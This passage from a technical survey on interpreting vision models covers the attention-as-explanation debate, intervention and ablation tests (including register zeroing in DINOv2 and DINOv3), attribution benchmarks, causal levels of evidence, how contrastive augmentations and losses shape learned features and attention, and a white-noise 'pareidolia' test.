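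With three seeds, this is only weak evidence of no effect. The 95% intervals around those averages were ±2.6 to ±7.7 points, so an effect of a few points remains possible. The penalty also moved redundancy away from the fine-tuned models' level, and Ponnock didn't test moving it toward that level.

The intervention was also milder than "half the difference" suggests. Under the strongest penalty, the students' attention was still within 0.014 nats of the teacher's, about as close as without the penalty. Someone comparing the maps would probably have seen no difference. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what a large change to the attention would do.

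Ponnock concludes that the early gap probably lies in the features rather than the attention. He calls this an inference from elimination and intervention, because he did not measure the deficient features themselves. All the models were small and used the same dataset and teacher.

The size of the gap also depends on the definition of robustness. Some researchers define it as how far a model's accuracy on shifted images is above or below what its ordinary accuracy would predict. By this measure, the attention-transfer students were ahead at the early stop for two of the three seeds. The average also combines collections with different results. After full training, the fine-tuned models still led by 2.5 to 3.8 points on ImageNet-A, but the attention-transfer students led on ImageNet-R.

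The result was different under artificial corruptions such as noise, where the models with the most stable attention maps lost the largest share of their accuracy. The attention-transfer students' maps for clean and corrupted images had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for fine-tuning and 0.75 for training on labels alone. But after full training, the students kept only about 71% of their accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 75% for a fine-tuned model and 72% for one trained on labels alone. Ponnock tested only one seed each of the fine-tuned and labels-only models, so the order could change with more runs.

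## Whether a feature or an attention pattern affects the output

A feature can recur in every training run and keep its meaning on unfamiliar images without having any influence on the model's output. Suppose a layer describes a photograph with two numbers, h₁ for how beak-like its shapes are and h₂ for how much blue-green water it contains, and a classifier computes the kingfisher score as

s = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂

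h₁ and h₂ are both high in most kingfisher photographs, so h₁ is correlated with the score. But lowering h₁ from 1 to 0 leaves the score unchanged, while the same change to h₂ lowers it by 2.

Looking at more photographs of the same kind would not reveal whether a feature affects the output, because beaks and water keep appearing together. A researcher can find out with an intervention, which means setting one part of the network to a new value, running the rest as usual and comparing the new output with the original. An intervention that removes something is called an ablation.

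### The dispute over attention in text classifiers

Researchers first argued about interventions on attention in language processing. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the common assumption that the words with the most attention are responsible for a prediction. Their main classifiers used an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word while keeping a running memory. It produces a vector hₜ for each word, and an attention step gives each word a weight αₜ. The output is

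y = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ)

where the weights add up to 1, θ is learned, and σ turns the score into a probability.

If attention explains the output, the weights should agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for posts about hockey or baseball. Gradients agreed considerably better with a test that left out one word at a time than with attention.

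Different weights should also give different predictions. Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times, keeping the vectors hₜ fixed, and the output often hardly changed, even when one word had received most of the attention. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original attention stressed "waste" and the new attention stressed "was", but the prediction stayed the same.

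Such weights are easy to find because the formula can give the same score for very different sets of weights. Suppose a text has three words for which θ·hₜ is 3, 2 and 1. The weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give a score of 2, although they put weight on different words. The average film review in the experiment had 179 words, which allows far more ways to reach the same score. The exception was the task of recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, where a few words usually decide the positive cases and moving attention away from them did change the output.

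Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights after training, separately for each text, and so had not shown that any trained model would attend in this way. They also argued that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed four tests. The simplest was to train the classifier with equal weights for all words. On two news tasks this barely lowered performance (F1, an accuracy score with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so results on these tasks cannot settle whether attention explains anything. Next, they trained eight models from different random seeds to see how much attention varies from the seed alone. It varied little on short film reviews but a lot on summaries of patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's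 altered weights less surprising for those summaries.

For the third test, they trained a simple network that processes each word without its context and combined its results using weights taken from another model. The last test trained an adversary, a complete model that imitates the original's predictions while moving its attention away. Its loss was

L = TVD(yₐ, y_b) − λ·KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the adversary and b the original, TVD measures the difference in their predictions, KL the difference in their attention, and λ sets the balance. The table gives F1 scores.

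| Task | LSTM, learned attention | LSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, LSTM's attention | Simple network, adversary's attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

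Adversaries existed for all four tasks, though their attention was less extreme than the weights Jain and Wallace had found for individual texts. The adversary used in the last column classified long film reviews as well as the original model (0.905), but its attention was a poor guide for the simple network.

Jain and Wallace showed that an attention map over an LSTM often doesn't identify the words a prediction depends on, because very different maps can produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that this should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation. They showed that the learned weights aren't arbitrary and contain information about which words matter for the task. But their evidence is that a second network can use the weights. Like a successful probe, this doesn't show how far the LSTM's own prediction depends on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that an explanation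 can be useful if people find it plausible, even if it isn't faithful, but on faithfulness the evidence favours Jain and Wallace.

### From text classifiers to vision transformers

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides relied mainly on experiments, so their results need not hold for other architectures. The correlations were probably weak because, as Jain and Wallace suspected, the LSTM's vector for one word can contain information about all the others. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. The same problem should still affect a vision transformer's last-layer attention, because the model mixes its tokens in every layer.

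Attention weights can also be changed without affecting the output of a self-supervised model, even though that output is a long vector rather than a single probability. In the base model, each head's [CLS] row has 197 weights, which the head uses to compute a weighted sum of value vectors of length 64. Keeping that sum the same imposes 64 equations, and the weights must still add up to 1. That leaves at least 197 − 65 = 132 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the result. Softmax makes every weight positive, so small changes in these directions are always possible, but large ones would make some weights negative. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies, since a trained model might never produce the altered weights.

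Swapping attention weights is a weaker test in vision transformers than in the text classifiers, where all information about the words reaches the output through one weighted sum. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to what the [CLS] token already contains, so changing the attention in the last layer alters only the final addition. A small effect could mean that earlier layers had already supplied the necessary information.

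Researchers have proposed several corrections to raw attention. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists one that removes the part of the weights that cannot affect a layer's result and another that takes the size of the transformed vectors into account. Attention rollout addresses the mixing of tokens. With A_L as the attention matrix of layer L averaged over its heads, and I as the identity matrix, it computes

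R_L = ½(A_L + I)R_{L−1}, starting from R₀ = I

The identity matrix represents the information that skips the attention step. If patch 57 drew 30% of its attention from patch 12 in the previous layer, rollout passes 15% of any weight on patch 57 back to patch 12. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) object in *There is More to Attention* that averaging the heads blurs important patterns. They instead multiply the matrices separately for each head and keep only the values far above that head's average. Both methods ignore the value vectors and the model's output, unless one adds gradients for a chosen class, as Ayyar and colleagues do in a second version.

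### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test checks a map by replacing the highest-scoring pixels first, with grey, black or a blur, and recording the class probability after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, so the area under the probability curve should be small. An insertion test starts from a blank or heavily blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. If the map is faithful, the probability should rise quickly, so the area should be large.

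Ayyar and colleagues applied both tests to a transformer that classifies Mexican buildings by architectural period. AttnLRP in the table is a version of LRP with rules for attention layers.

| Map | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.848 | 0.345 |
| Filtered attention | 0.867 | 0.323 |
| Filtered attention with class gradients | 0.878 | 0.282 |
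| AttnLRP | 0.552 | 0.315 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.820 | 0.414 |

AttnLRP did better than rollout and Grad-CAM on deletion and far worse than both on insertion. The two tests are supposed to measure the same property, so at least one of them must also be affected by something else, possibly the shape of the map. Restoring scattered pixels produces specks on a blank background, while restoring one compact region produces a recognisable piece of a building.

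Such specks illustrate the main weakness of these tests, which is that the altered images are unlike anything in the training data. If a grey square covers the kingfisher's head and the score falls, the classifier may have relied on the head, or it may respond unpredictably to grey squares because it was not trained to treat them as missing information. MAE, for example, responds strongly to missing pixels.

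Deletion can also miss a real dependence. Suppose a classifier can recognise a kingfisher from either its beak or its orange cheek. Removing just one of them has no effect, although the output depends on the pair. A cumulative test eventually removes both, but the result then also depends on what else it has removed by then.

### A benchmark of attribution methods from August 2026

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight pretrained classifiers, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs throughout. Two of the classifiers were a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and an ordinary vision transformer (ViT-B/16). The other six were newer designs that restrict attention to parts of the image, combine it with convolution, or replace softmax attention with a linear form that needs less computation.

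The table shows some of the results. The "pointing" score is the share of images in which the map's highest point fell inside a box around the object. Random points would score 0.61. Instability measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly.

| Method | Pointing, ResNet-50 | Pointing, ViT-B/16 | Pointing, a linear-attention model | Instability, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
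| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 1.94 |
| Grad-CAM++ (a variant with higher-order gradients) | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 17.18 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| Attention rollout | not applicable | 0.64 | not applicable | 0.09 |

The rankings of methods by pointing score had an average correlation of only 0.35 between pairs of classifiers, so a method's success on a convolutional network was a poor guide to its success on other classifiers. Rollout was by far the most stable method on the ordinary transformer, but its maps were nearly flat and pointed at the object barely more often than chance.

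A high pointing score is easy to get because the boxes are large and central. When Nishankar and colleagues measured the share of a map's total score that fell inside the object's exact outline, no method they tested this way exceeded 60% on any classifier.

These measures concern objects and stability, but the benchmark also included two tests of faithfulness. Neither found a significant difference between methods. The first, "faithfulness correlation", overwrites a random set of input values, repeats this 20 times, and correlates the changes in output with the total map score of the overwritten values. All the averages lay between −0.07 and 0.09 (p = 0.57 for the difference between methods). The second test overwrites values in order of their score. It gave Grad-CAM 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on one of the newer transformers (p = 0.055 for the differences between methods, after correction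 for multiple tests).

The settings may have contributed to this failure. Each round of the first test changed only 224 values, less than half a percent of the image, which may have been too few to affect the output much. Nishankar and colleagues also took the absolute value of every map before scoring it. A pixel that counts strongly against a class then looks like strong evidence for it, and removing it changes the output in the opposite of the expected direction. They limit their conclusion to the standard configuration of the test. The benchmark gives good reasons to distrust some methods on some architectures, but it doesn't identify a method that is faithful on transformers.

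### What happens when registers are zeroed

Interventions can also act inside the network. The usual choice is zero-ablation, which replaces a token's vector with zeros and raises the same difficulty as placing a grey square in an image. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) examined this problem for registers, the extra tokens that hold global information, in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*.

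They tested DINOv2 with four registers and DINOv3, which also has four. After every layer, they replaced the register vectors and let the rest of the network continue. Besides zeros, they tried three replacements that resemble real register vectors:

- The mean replacement was the average register vector for that layer over 5,000 images.
- The noise replacement was random, with the same mean and variance as real registers.
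- The shuffled replacement came from other images in the batch, with a new shuffle at every layer.

The table shows the results for the Small models. Classification is the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet, and segmentation is the average overlap between predicted and true object regions on PASCAL VOC.

| Registers | Classification, DINOv2 with registers | Classification, DINOv3 | Segmentation, DINOv2 with registers | Segmentation, DINOv3 |
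|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.3% | 62.0% | 71.3% | 78.5% |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 25.4% | 61.7% | 47.6% |
| Mean | 67.0% | 62.1% | 71.6% | 78.6% |
| Noise | 67.0% | 62.0% | 71.5% | 78.6% |
| Shuffled | 67.8% | 62.0% | 71.2% | 78.6% |

Zeroing the registers lowered DINOv3's classification accuracy by 36.6 points and its segmentation score by 30.9 points. The other replacements also destroyed or exchanged the registers' information about each image, but all of them stayed within about one point of the unchanged model. The same was true for matching corresponding patches between two images, and for the larger Base models. The drop from zeroing therefore doesn't show that the model needs the registers' information about each image.

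The damage from zeroing must therefore come mostly from the zeros themselves. They disturbed attention throughout the network, and by the last layer of DINOv3 it had changed more than 100 times as much as under mean replacement (Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.177 versus 0.001). Zeroing four randomly chosen patch tokens lowered the Small models' performance by at most one point, so the networks are especially sensitive to zeros in the register positions.

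Parodi and colleagues also checked whether the milder replacements changed anything inside the network. With registers replaced, DINOv2's patch vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.96 with the originals, a real but modest change. For DINOv3, the similarity was 0.998 or more. Either DINOv3 makes little use of the image-specific content in its registers, or its registers differ little between images. A linear probe could recover class information from individual registers, so they do vary somewhat, but that variation seems unnecessary for these tasks.

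The registers nevertheless receive a lot of attention. In the last layer, 17.9% of the [CLS] token's attention goes to registers in the small DINOv2 and 29.1% in the small DINOv3. If attention were spread equally over the 196 patches, four registers and the [CLS] token, the DINOv3 registers would receive only 2%. Yet the probe would still recognise the kingfisher if the registers were replaced with those from another photograph.

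The attention formula shows how both can be true. A head's result is

Σᵣ aᵣvᵣ + Σₚ aₚvₚ

where r runs over the registers and p over the other tokens. If the register values vᵣ are nearly the same for every image, the first sum adds a fixed vector whose strength depends on the weights aᵣ. The registers then affect the result, and by taking 29% of the attention they also reduce what the other tokens can contribute, but they say little about this particular photograph. Heavy attention to a token therefore need not mean that the output depends on image-specific content in that token. This agrees with Jiang and colleagues' finding that a fixed key and value could restore OpenCLIP's accuracy after they removed its outliers.

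Some of the study's other conclusions are less well supported. Replacing the [CLS] vector with its mean reduced classification accuracy to 0.1%, whereas Parodi and colleagues found that replacing registers did no harm. But the probe reads the [CLS] vector, so it must perform at chance when that vector is the same for every image. They also conclude that registers keep patch features from depending on [CLS], because zeroing [CLS] lowered segmentation by 37.1 points in DINOv2 without registers and by less than one point in the models with them. But they themselves argue that zeroing can exaggerate effects.

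The models were also fairly small. Darcet and colleagues found outliers only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2, so registers may matter more in those sizes than in the Small and Base models. Parodi and colleagues limit their claim to frozen features and leave open whether the content of registers matters after fine-tuning.

Zeroing is less of a problem for a sparse autoencoder feature, as in Li's comparison of ablations across seeds. The feature is inactive on most tokens, so zero is an ordinary value for it. However, a patch that shows a beak but has no active beak feature may still be an unusual combination.

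### A reproducible map that was faithful on one task

Interventions can also test whether an attention map identifies the parts of a network that matter to its output. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* ran this test on the fake-voice detector whose attention map was stable under resampling. The detector must recognise both synthetic speech and replayed recordings of real people. It combines WavLM, a self-supervised speech network, with 152 hand-designed measurements of sound, such as irregularities in the voice and the frequency response of the recording equipment. Six groups of measurements act as queries that attend to 13 of WavLM's layers, giving a 6 × 13 map.

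The rank correlation between resampled maps averaged 0.99, but attention matched the layers' importance only for replayed recordings. For those recordings, removing a layer from the attention step tended to raise the error rate more if the layer had received more attention (correlation 0.62, p = 0.03). For synthetic speech, the study found no evidence of such a link (correlation −0.28, p = 0.35).

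A second intervention, which set the result of the attention step to zero, suggests why. The classifier receives that result, which the map describes, along with a plain average of the WavLM layers, so it can bypass attention. Without the attention result, the error rate rose from 2.00% to 2.76% on replayed recordings but fell from 2.19% to 1.52% on synthetic speech. WavLM apparently already represents the traces of synthetic speech, while its training encourages it to ignore the effects of recording equipment, which reveal a replay.

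With only 13 layers, the correlations are imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 0.9 for replayed recordings and −0.7 to 0.3 for synthetic speech. According to the study, neighbouring layers contain similar information and can compensate for a missing one, so the test may have been too coarse to detect faithfulness on synthetic speech. Both interventions set values to zero without controls like those in the register study, so the zeros themselves could have caused part of the measured effects. This objection is weaker for the finding on synthetic speech, where zeroing the attention result improved the detector.

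### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about a model's internals by the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal ladder. An associational claim is about what occurs together, an interventional claim is about what happens when someone changes part of the system, and a counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence from one level does not justify a claim at a higher level. Their worked example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. The table applies the same reasoning to the kingfisher.

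| Level | Example of evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe finds beaks in a layer's vectors | Beaks are decodable from this layer | The classifier uses beaks |
| Intervention | Removing a beak direction lowers the average score on 500 photographs | Removing this direction changes the score on such photographs | This is the only way the classifier recognises kingfishers |
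| Counterfactual | For this photograph, the score would have fallen without the direction | The direction mattered to this result | It matters in other photographs |

In their notation, the associational question is whether p(y | h) differs from p(y), where h is the feature and y is the output. The interventional question concerns p(y | do(h := h̃)), where "do" means that the researcher sets h to the value h̃. An interventional claim therefore depends on the value chosen. The register study supports the claim that zeroing the registers harms DINOv3, but not the claim that DINOv3 depends on what its registers contain about each image, which concerns a different intervention.

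Joshi and colleagues also warn against confusing sufficient causes with necessary ones. Copying a component's activity from one run into another may be enough to change the output, even if the model could have produced the same output without that component. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives an object to the other, whose name is the right answer. A sparse autoencoder produced features that responded strongly to individual names. Removing one lowered the model's preference for the right name by about 0.7 logits (scores before softmax), compared with an average preference of 3.73. Yet the model still chose correctly on 98% of the prompts after fifteen such features were removed at once.

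The most selective features also tended to have weaker effects (a correlation of −0.56). Selectivity was therefore a poor guide to influence in this experiment, even though a feature that responds to one thing alone looks ideal on a heat map. When Munigety changed the wording or used new names, the features' effects on the output weakened considerably, even where they still responded to the right inputs. A feature's activations can therefore pass a test of stability under shift while its role in the computation changes. The experiment covered one task in a small language model, so how common the pattern is in vision models remains unknown.

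A heat map for a single photograph usually implies that the output would have been different without the marked region or feature. Joshi and colleagues consider such counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without further assumptions about what stays fixed. Part of this difficulty disappears for a frozen vision model. Because the network has no randomness at test time, one can run the same photograph again with one direction removed and see exactly what changes. But this only shows the effect of editing the vector. Whether the edit corresponds to, for example, a kingfisher without a beak depends on what else that direction encodes and on whether later layers process the edited vector as they would process a real photograph of such a bird.

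Some researchers think these standards are stricter than necessary. Nanda and colleagues (2025), as Joshi and colleagues describe them, take the pragmatic view that interpretability should be judged by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. On this view, if removing the beak direction reliably corrects mistakes, it may not matter whether that direction is the classifier's own variable. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the test task is weak evidence about new conditions unless other explanations that would fail there have also been ruled out. The two positions are closest when someone uses the edit only on images like those in the test. A hospital that buys a new scanner can no longer assume its images are like those, so it would have to repeat the intervention on the new ones.

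## Whether the training objective produces the feature

Editing a trained network can show that its kingfisher score depends on a beak direction, but not whether the training objective produced that direction. The direction's origin matters for any claim about a training method and for anyone who wants to train a model whose maps are easier to read.

### Changing the loss and nothing else

The direct test is to train the model again with a different loss. Let m be a measurement of the feature, such as the accuracy of a beak probe, and let θ(L, D, A, s) be the network that comes out of training with loss L, data D, architecture A and seed s. The effect of replacing loss L₀ with L₁ is the average over seeds of

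m(θ(L₁, D, A, s)) − m(θ(L₀, D, A, s))

Joshi and colleagues would call this the estimand, meaning the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. Data and architecture are the same in both terms, so they cannot explain the difference between them. Averaging over seeds is necessary because two runs with the same loss function also differ.

Comparing released models mixes the effect of the training objective with the effects of other differences. DINOv2 has a patch-level loss that DINO lacks, but it also learned from far more images and uses patches of another size. Any of these could account for a difference between their maps. Darcet and colleagues found the bright outlier patches in a transformer trained on labels as well as in DINOv2. Someone who had compared only DINO and DINOv2 might have mistakenly attributed the outliers to DINOv2's losses.

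Whether the training objective produced a feature does not determine whether the feature affects the output. A classifier trained later can ignore a feature that the loss produced, or depend on one, such as the colour of the water, that many different losses would have produced from the same photographs.

### How augmentations decide what a contrastive model keeps

In contrastive learning, the random cropping and recolouring of each image is part of the objective, because the network lowers its loss by representing whatever survives these changes. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a theorem. It treats an image as x = f(c, s), where the content c contains the factors that never change between two views and the style s contains those that may. These definitions depend only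 on the augmentations, so if every view is recoloured, colour is style, even if it is the best way to tell two birds apart.

The theorem concerns a network g that minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

where x and x̃ are two views of an image. The first term is zero if both views get the same vector. H is the entropy, which is high when the vectors of different images spread evenly over the available space. With many negative examples, the usual contrastive loss approximates this combination.

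If g responded to a style factor, views that differ in that factor would get different vectors and the first term would rise above zero. If g left out some of the content, it would lose information that could have spread the vectors further. The best g therefore contains all of the content and none of the style.

This result requires several assumptions:

- The image determines its factors, through a smooth and invertible f.
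- Augmentation leaves the content exactly unchanged, and every style factor has some chance of moving to any nearby value.
- The representation has as many entries as there are content factors.
- Training has unlimited data and reaches the best solution.

The factors may depend on one another, which many earlier results did not allow. But the guarantee is weaker than identifiability up to a linear map, because two runs may encode the same content through different nonlinear transformations.

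von Kügelgen and colleagues also tested augmentations on rendered pictures of seven objects, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon, with known positions, rotations and colours. They trained a ResNet-18 with the same contrastive loss each time and changed only the augmentations, using three seeds for each setting. The table shows how well they could predict each property from the learned vectors. The figures are accuracy for the object's class and R² for the rest.

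| Augmentation | Class | Object position | Object rotation | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

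With small crops alone, the network represented the background's hue perfectly and none of the other features in the table. Its accuracy on the object's class was at chance for seven classes. Two crops of one picture share a background colour, so that colour was enough to match them. Colour distortion removed this shortcut, and the network then represented the class perfectly. The images, architecture and form of the loss stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the augmentations determine which features the network learns. Such a network, trained on kingfisher photographs with crops alone, might represent little more than the colour of the river.

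The experiment also departs from the theorem in one respect. Cropping doesn't change an object's class, so class should count as content and be recoverable in every row of the table, but it isn't. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that real augmentations break the theorem's assumptions, for example by changing several factors together or by adding variation that the original pictures lack. Joshi and colleagues describe a similar limit in text. If every pair of training examples changes both sentiment and topic, no method can separate the two from those pairs.

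A probe may still decode a property that the loss discards if that property depends on one the loss keeps. In a test on artificial data, von Kügelgen and colleagues could barely predict style from the representation when all the factors were independent (R² of 0.06). When style depended on content, R² rose to 0.80, although the representation still encoded essentially only content. A probe could likewise predict water colour from a network that represents only the species of bird, if the two are correlated.

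Augmentations require particular caution in medical imaging. For example, a model trained on recoloured tissue samples may discard the stain colours that a pathologist uses, and no saliency method can then recover them.

### A training objective with a guarantee for attribution maps

A network can represent the right factors and still have misleading gradients. Suppose two hidden factors produce two measurements, x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₁ + z₂. A network that recovers z₂ exactly computes x₂ − x₁. The gradient of this output is (−1, 1), so a gradient map marks both measurements equally, although z₂ has no influence on x₁.

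Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues (2025), in *Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning*, give conditions under which one can recover the true pattern of influence. Their method extends CEBRA, the contrastive method for brain recordings. It trains a network f with one contrastive loss for each group of factors and adds the penalty

λ‖J_f(x)‖²

where J_f is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs.

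If the contrastive part succeeds, f(g(z)) = Bz, where g is the process that turned the factors z into data and B mixes factors only within a group. Differentiating both sides gives J_f J_g = B. The true pattern of influence is in J_g, which has a zero wherever a factor doesn't affect a measurement.

This equation alone does not determine J_f when there are more measurements than factors. If x₃ is a copy of x₂, the network can compute z₂ as x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₁, or any mixture of the two. These all give the same output on the data but have different gradients, which may be one reason gradient maps vary so much between seeds. The penalty selects the solution with the smallest derivatives, which uses x₂ and x₃ equally. Schneider and colleagues prove that the pseudo-inverse of J_f (a generalised inverse for matrices that are not square) then equals J_g B⁻¹. This matrix has zeros wherever a measurement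 is unrelated to a group of factors.

The guarantee depends on the data being time series. Training also requires labels for every group of factors except one, which the network can learn from the order of events alone. Photographs on the web have no time order and no labels for pose and lighting, so they don't meet these conditions. The guarantee also assumes unlimited data and an exact minimum of the loss. Schneider and colleagues simulated ten datasets of 100,000 time steps from 50 artificial neurons. One group of factors drove all 50 neurons and another drove only 25, so the correct map was known.

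The recovered map also shows something different from a saliency map. In the example with two measurements, the network's output for z₂ depends on x₁, which it subtracts, so a faithful account of the network has to include x₁. The method leaves x₁ blank because the factor z₂ never affected it. This is useful to a scientist studying neurons, who wants to know which measurements each factor affects, but it would hide part of the calculation from someone checking a classifier.

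The same work offers a check on whether there is anything to explain. If the labels used in training are unrelated to the data, the contrastive loss cannot fall below log N, where N is the number of negative examples. A loss near that value means the network has not found a feature for those labels.

### How the type of loss shapes attention

Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, compared Base-size transformers trained with MoCo v3, a contrastive method, and SimMIM, which predicts the pixels of hidden patches. They measured attention distance, the attention-weighted average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to. It was much larger in the later layers of the contrastive model.

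To find out whether different patches attend to different places, they treated attention as a joint distribution over query patches q and attended patches k, and computed the normalised mutual information

I(q, k) / √(H(q)H(k))

This measure is 0 if every patch has the same attention map and 1 if each patch attends only to itself. In the later layers, it was much lower for the contrastive model than for SimMIM. Almost every patch and head in those layers of the contrastive model had the same map, which showed the outline of the main object. SimMIM's patches attended to their surroundings and to patches that resembled them. DINO behaved like the contrastive model, and MAE behaved like SimMIM. *Teaching Matters* came to similar conclusions.

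In the last layer of a contrastive model, the attention map from a patch on the river may look the same as the one from a patch on the bird's beak, so it would be a mistake to read either map as the context that its particular patch uses. This uniformity may also be why *Teaching Matters* got masks of similar quality when it replaced the [CLS] row with the average of the patches' rows.

Most of these comparisons used released models, which differ in more than their loss. Park and colleagues came closer to an intervention when they trained models on a weighted sum of the two losses,

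L = (1 − λ)L_masked + λL_contrastive

With λ = 0.2, attention depended on the query patch in the early layers and became uniform in the last ones. Some mixtures also outperformed either loss alone, both when a linear classifier was trained on frozen features and when the whole network was fine-tuned. Attention can therefore reflect one loss in the early layers and the other in the late ones. This is relevant to DINOv2 and DINOv3, which also combine two kinds of loss.

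Huang, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers*, proved that a similar difference arises in a simplified transformer with one layer and one head. In their model, an image consists of areas. All the patches in area i show the same visual feature vᵢ with strength zᵢ, and one "global" area is much larger than the others. If a hidden patch places attention aᵢ on the visible patches of area i, the network predicts its content as

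Σᵢ aᵢzᵢvᵢ

This is correct only if all of a patch's attention goes to its own area, so masked training leads each patch to attend there, wherever the area is.

In contrastive training, the similarity of two views is roughly proportional to Σᵢ aᵢ² when both have the same attention, where aᵢ is the share of attention on area i. With 75% of the attention on the global area and 25% on another, the sum is 0.625. Putting all of it on either area gives 1, so the loss is no lower for the global one. But training starts from even attention, which puts the most weight on the global area because it is the largest, and the gradient increases that lead until every patch attends to the global area.

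The proof covers the whole course of training, which is unusual. However, Huang and colleagues used a slightly different attention formula for the contrastive model and added noise to its images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. The theorem also doesn't cover DINO, which uses no negative examples.

### What Gram anchoring preserves

Gram anchoring is the loss term that DINOv3 adds to stop its patch features from deteriorating over long training runs. Without it, similarity maps, which colour each patch by how closely its vector matches that of a chosen patch, became noisy while image-level results kept improving. If each row of X is the patch vector of the current network, scaled to length 1, and X₀ holds the corresponding vectors from an earlier state of the teacher network, the extra loss is

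‖XXᵀ − X₀X₀ᵀ‖²

The entries of the Gram matrix XXᵀ are the cosine similarities between all pairs of patches. Like CKA, the loss doesn't change when all the vectors are rotated together, so the network can keep changing its features as long as the same patches remain similar to one another. The loss preserves whatever determined those similarities in the earlier network. This helps if the similarities reflected objects, but the loss would also preserve any faults in them.

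### The white-noise test

*Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports such a fault in the patch similarities of DINOv2 and DINOv3. Pareidolia is the human tendency to see a face in a cloud or a piece of toast. The researchers fed the models white noise, in which every pixel is random and independent of its neighbours, and looked for patterns in the patches' final-layer keys, the vectors that determine how much attention a patch receives. They chose keys because the standard methods for finding objects without labels compare patches by their keys.

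Lin and colleagues split the model's response to one noise image into perpendicular directions, ordered by variance, and drew each direction as a map over the patches. Neighbouring patches of white noise are unrelated, so any smooth pattern must come from the model. They used a statistic called Moran's I to measure whether neighbouring patches had similar values on each map. The leading directions that clearly passed this test form what they call the pareidolic subspace. The maps of these directions looked like smooth waves across the image in DINOv3 and faint gradients in DINO.

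A second measurement shows how much of the response is the same for every noise image. Let R₁ to R₈ be the keys for eight noise images, with the average over patches subtracted. The index is

κ = ⟨mean of R₁…R₄, mean of R₅…R₈⟩ / mean of ‖Rᵢ‖²

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product over all entries. The two halves come from unrelated images, so only a recurring pattern contributes to the numerator. If a fixed template and a fresh response to each image contribute equal energy, κ is about 0.5.

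Averaged over model sizes, κ in the last block was 0.22 for DINO, 0.68 for iBOT, 0.76 for DINOv2 and 0.95 for DINOv3. Nearly all of DINOv3's response to noise was therefore the same for every noise image. White noise is statistically the same everywhere in the image, so a template that recurs across noise images can depend only on each patch's position.

The pareidolic subspace is also present in photographs. On 500 images from PASCAL VOC 2007, it contained 8% of the directions and 53% of the variance between patches in the Base-size DINOv2, and 2% of the directions and 65% of the variance in the Base-size DINOv3.

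### Training pairs with and without the patch-level loss

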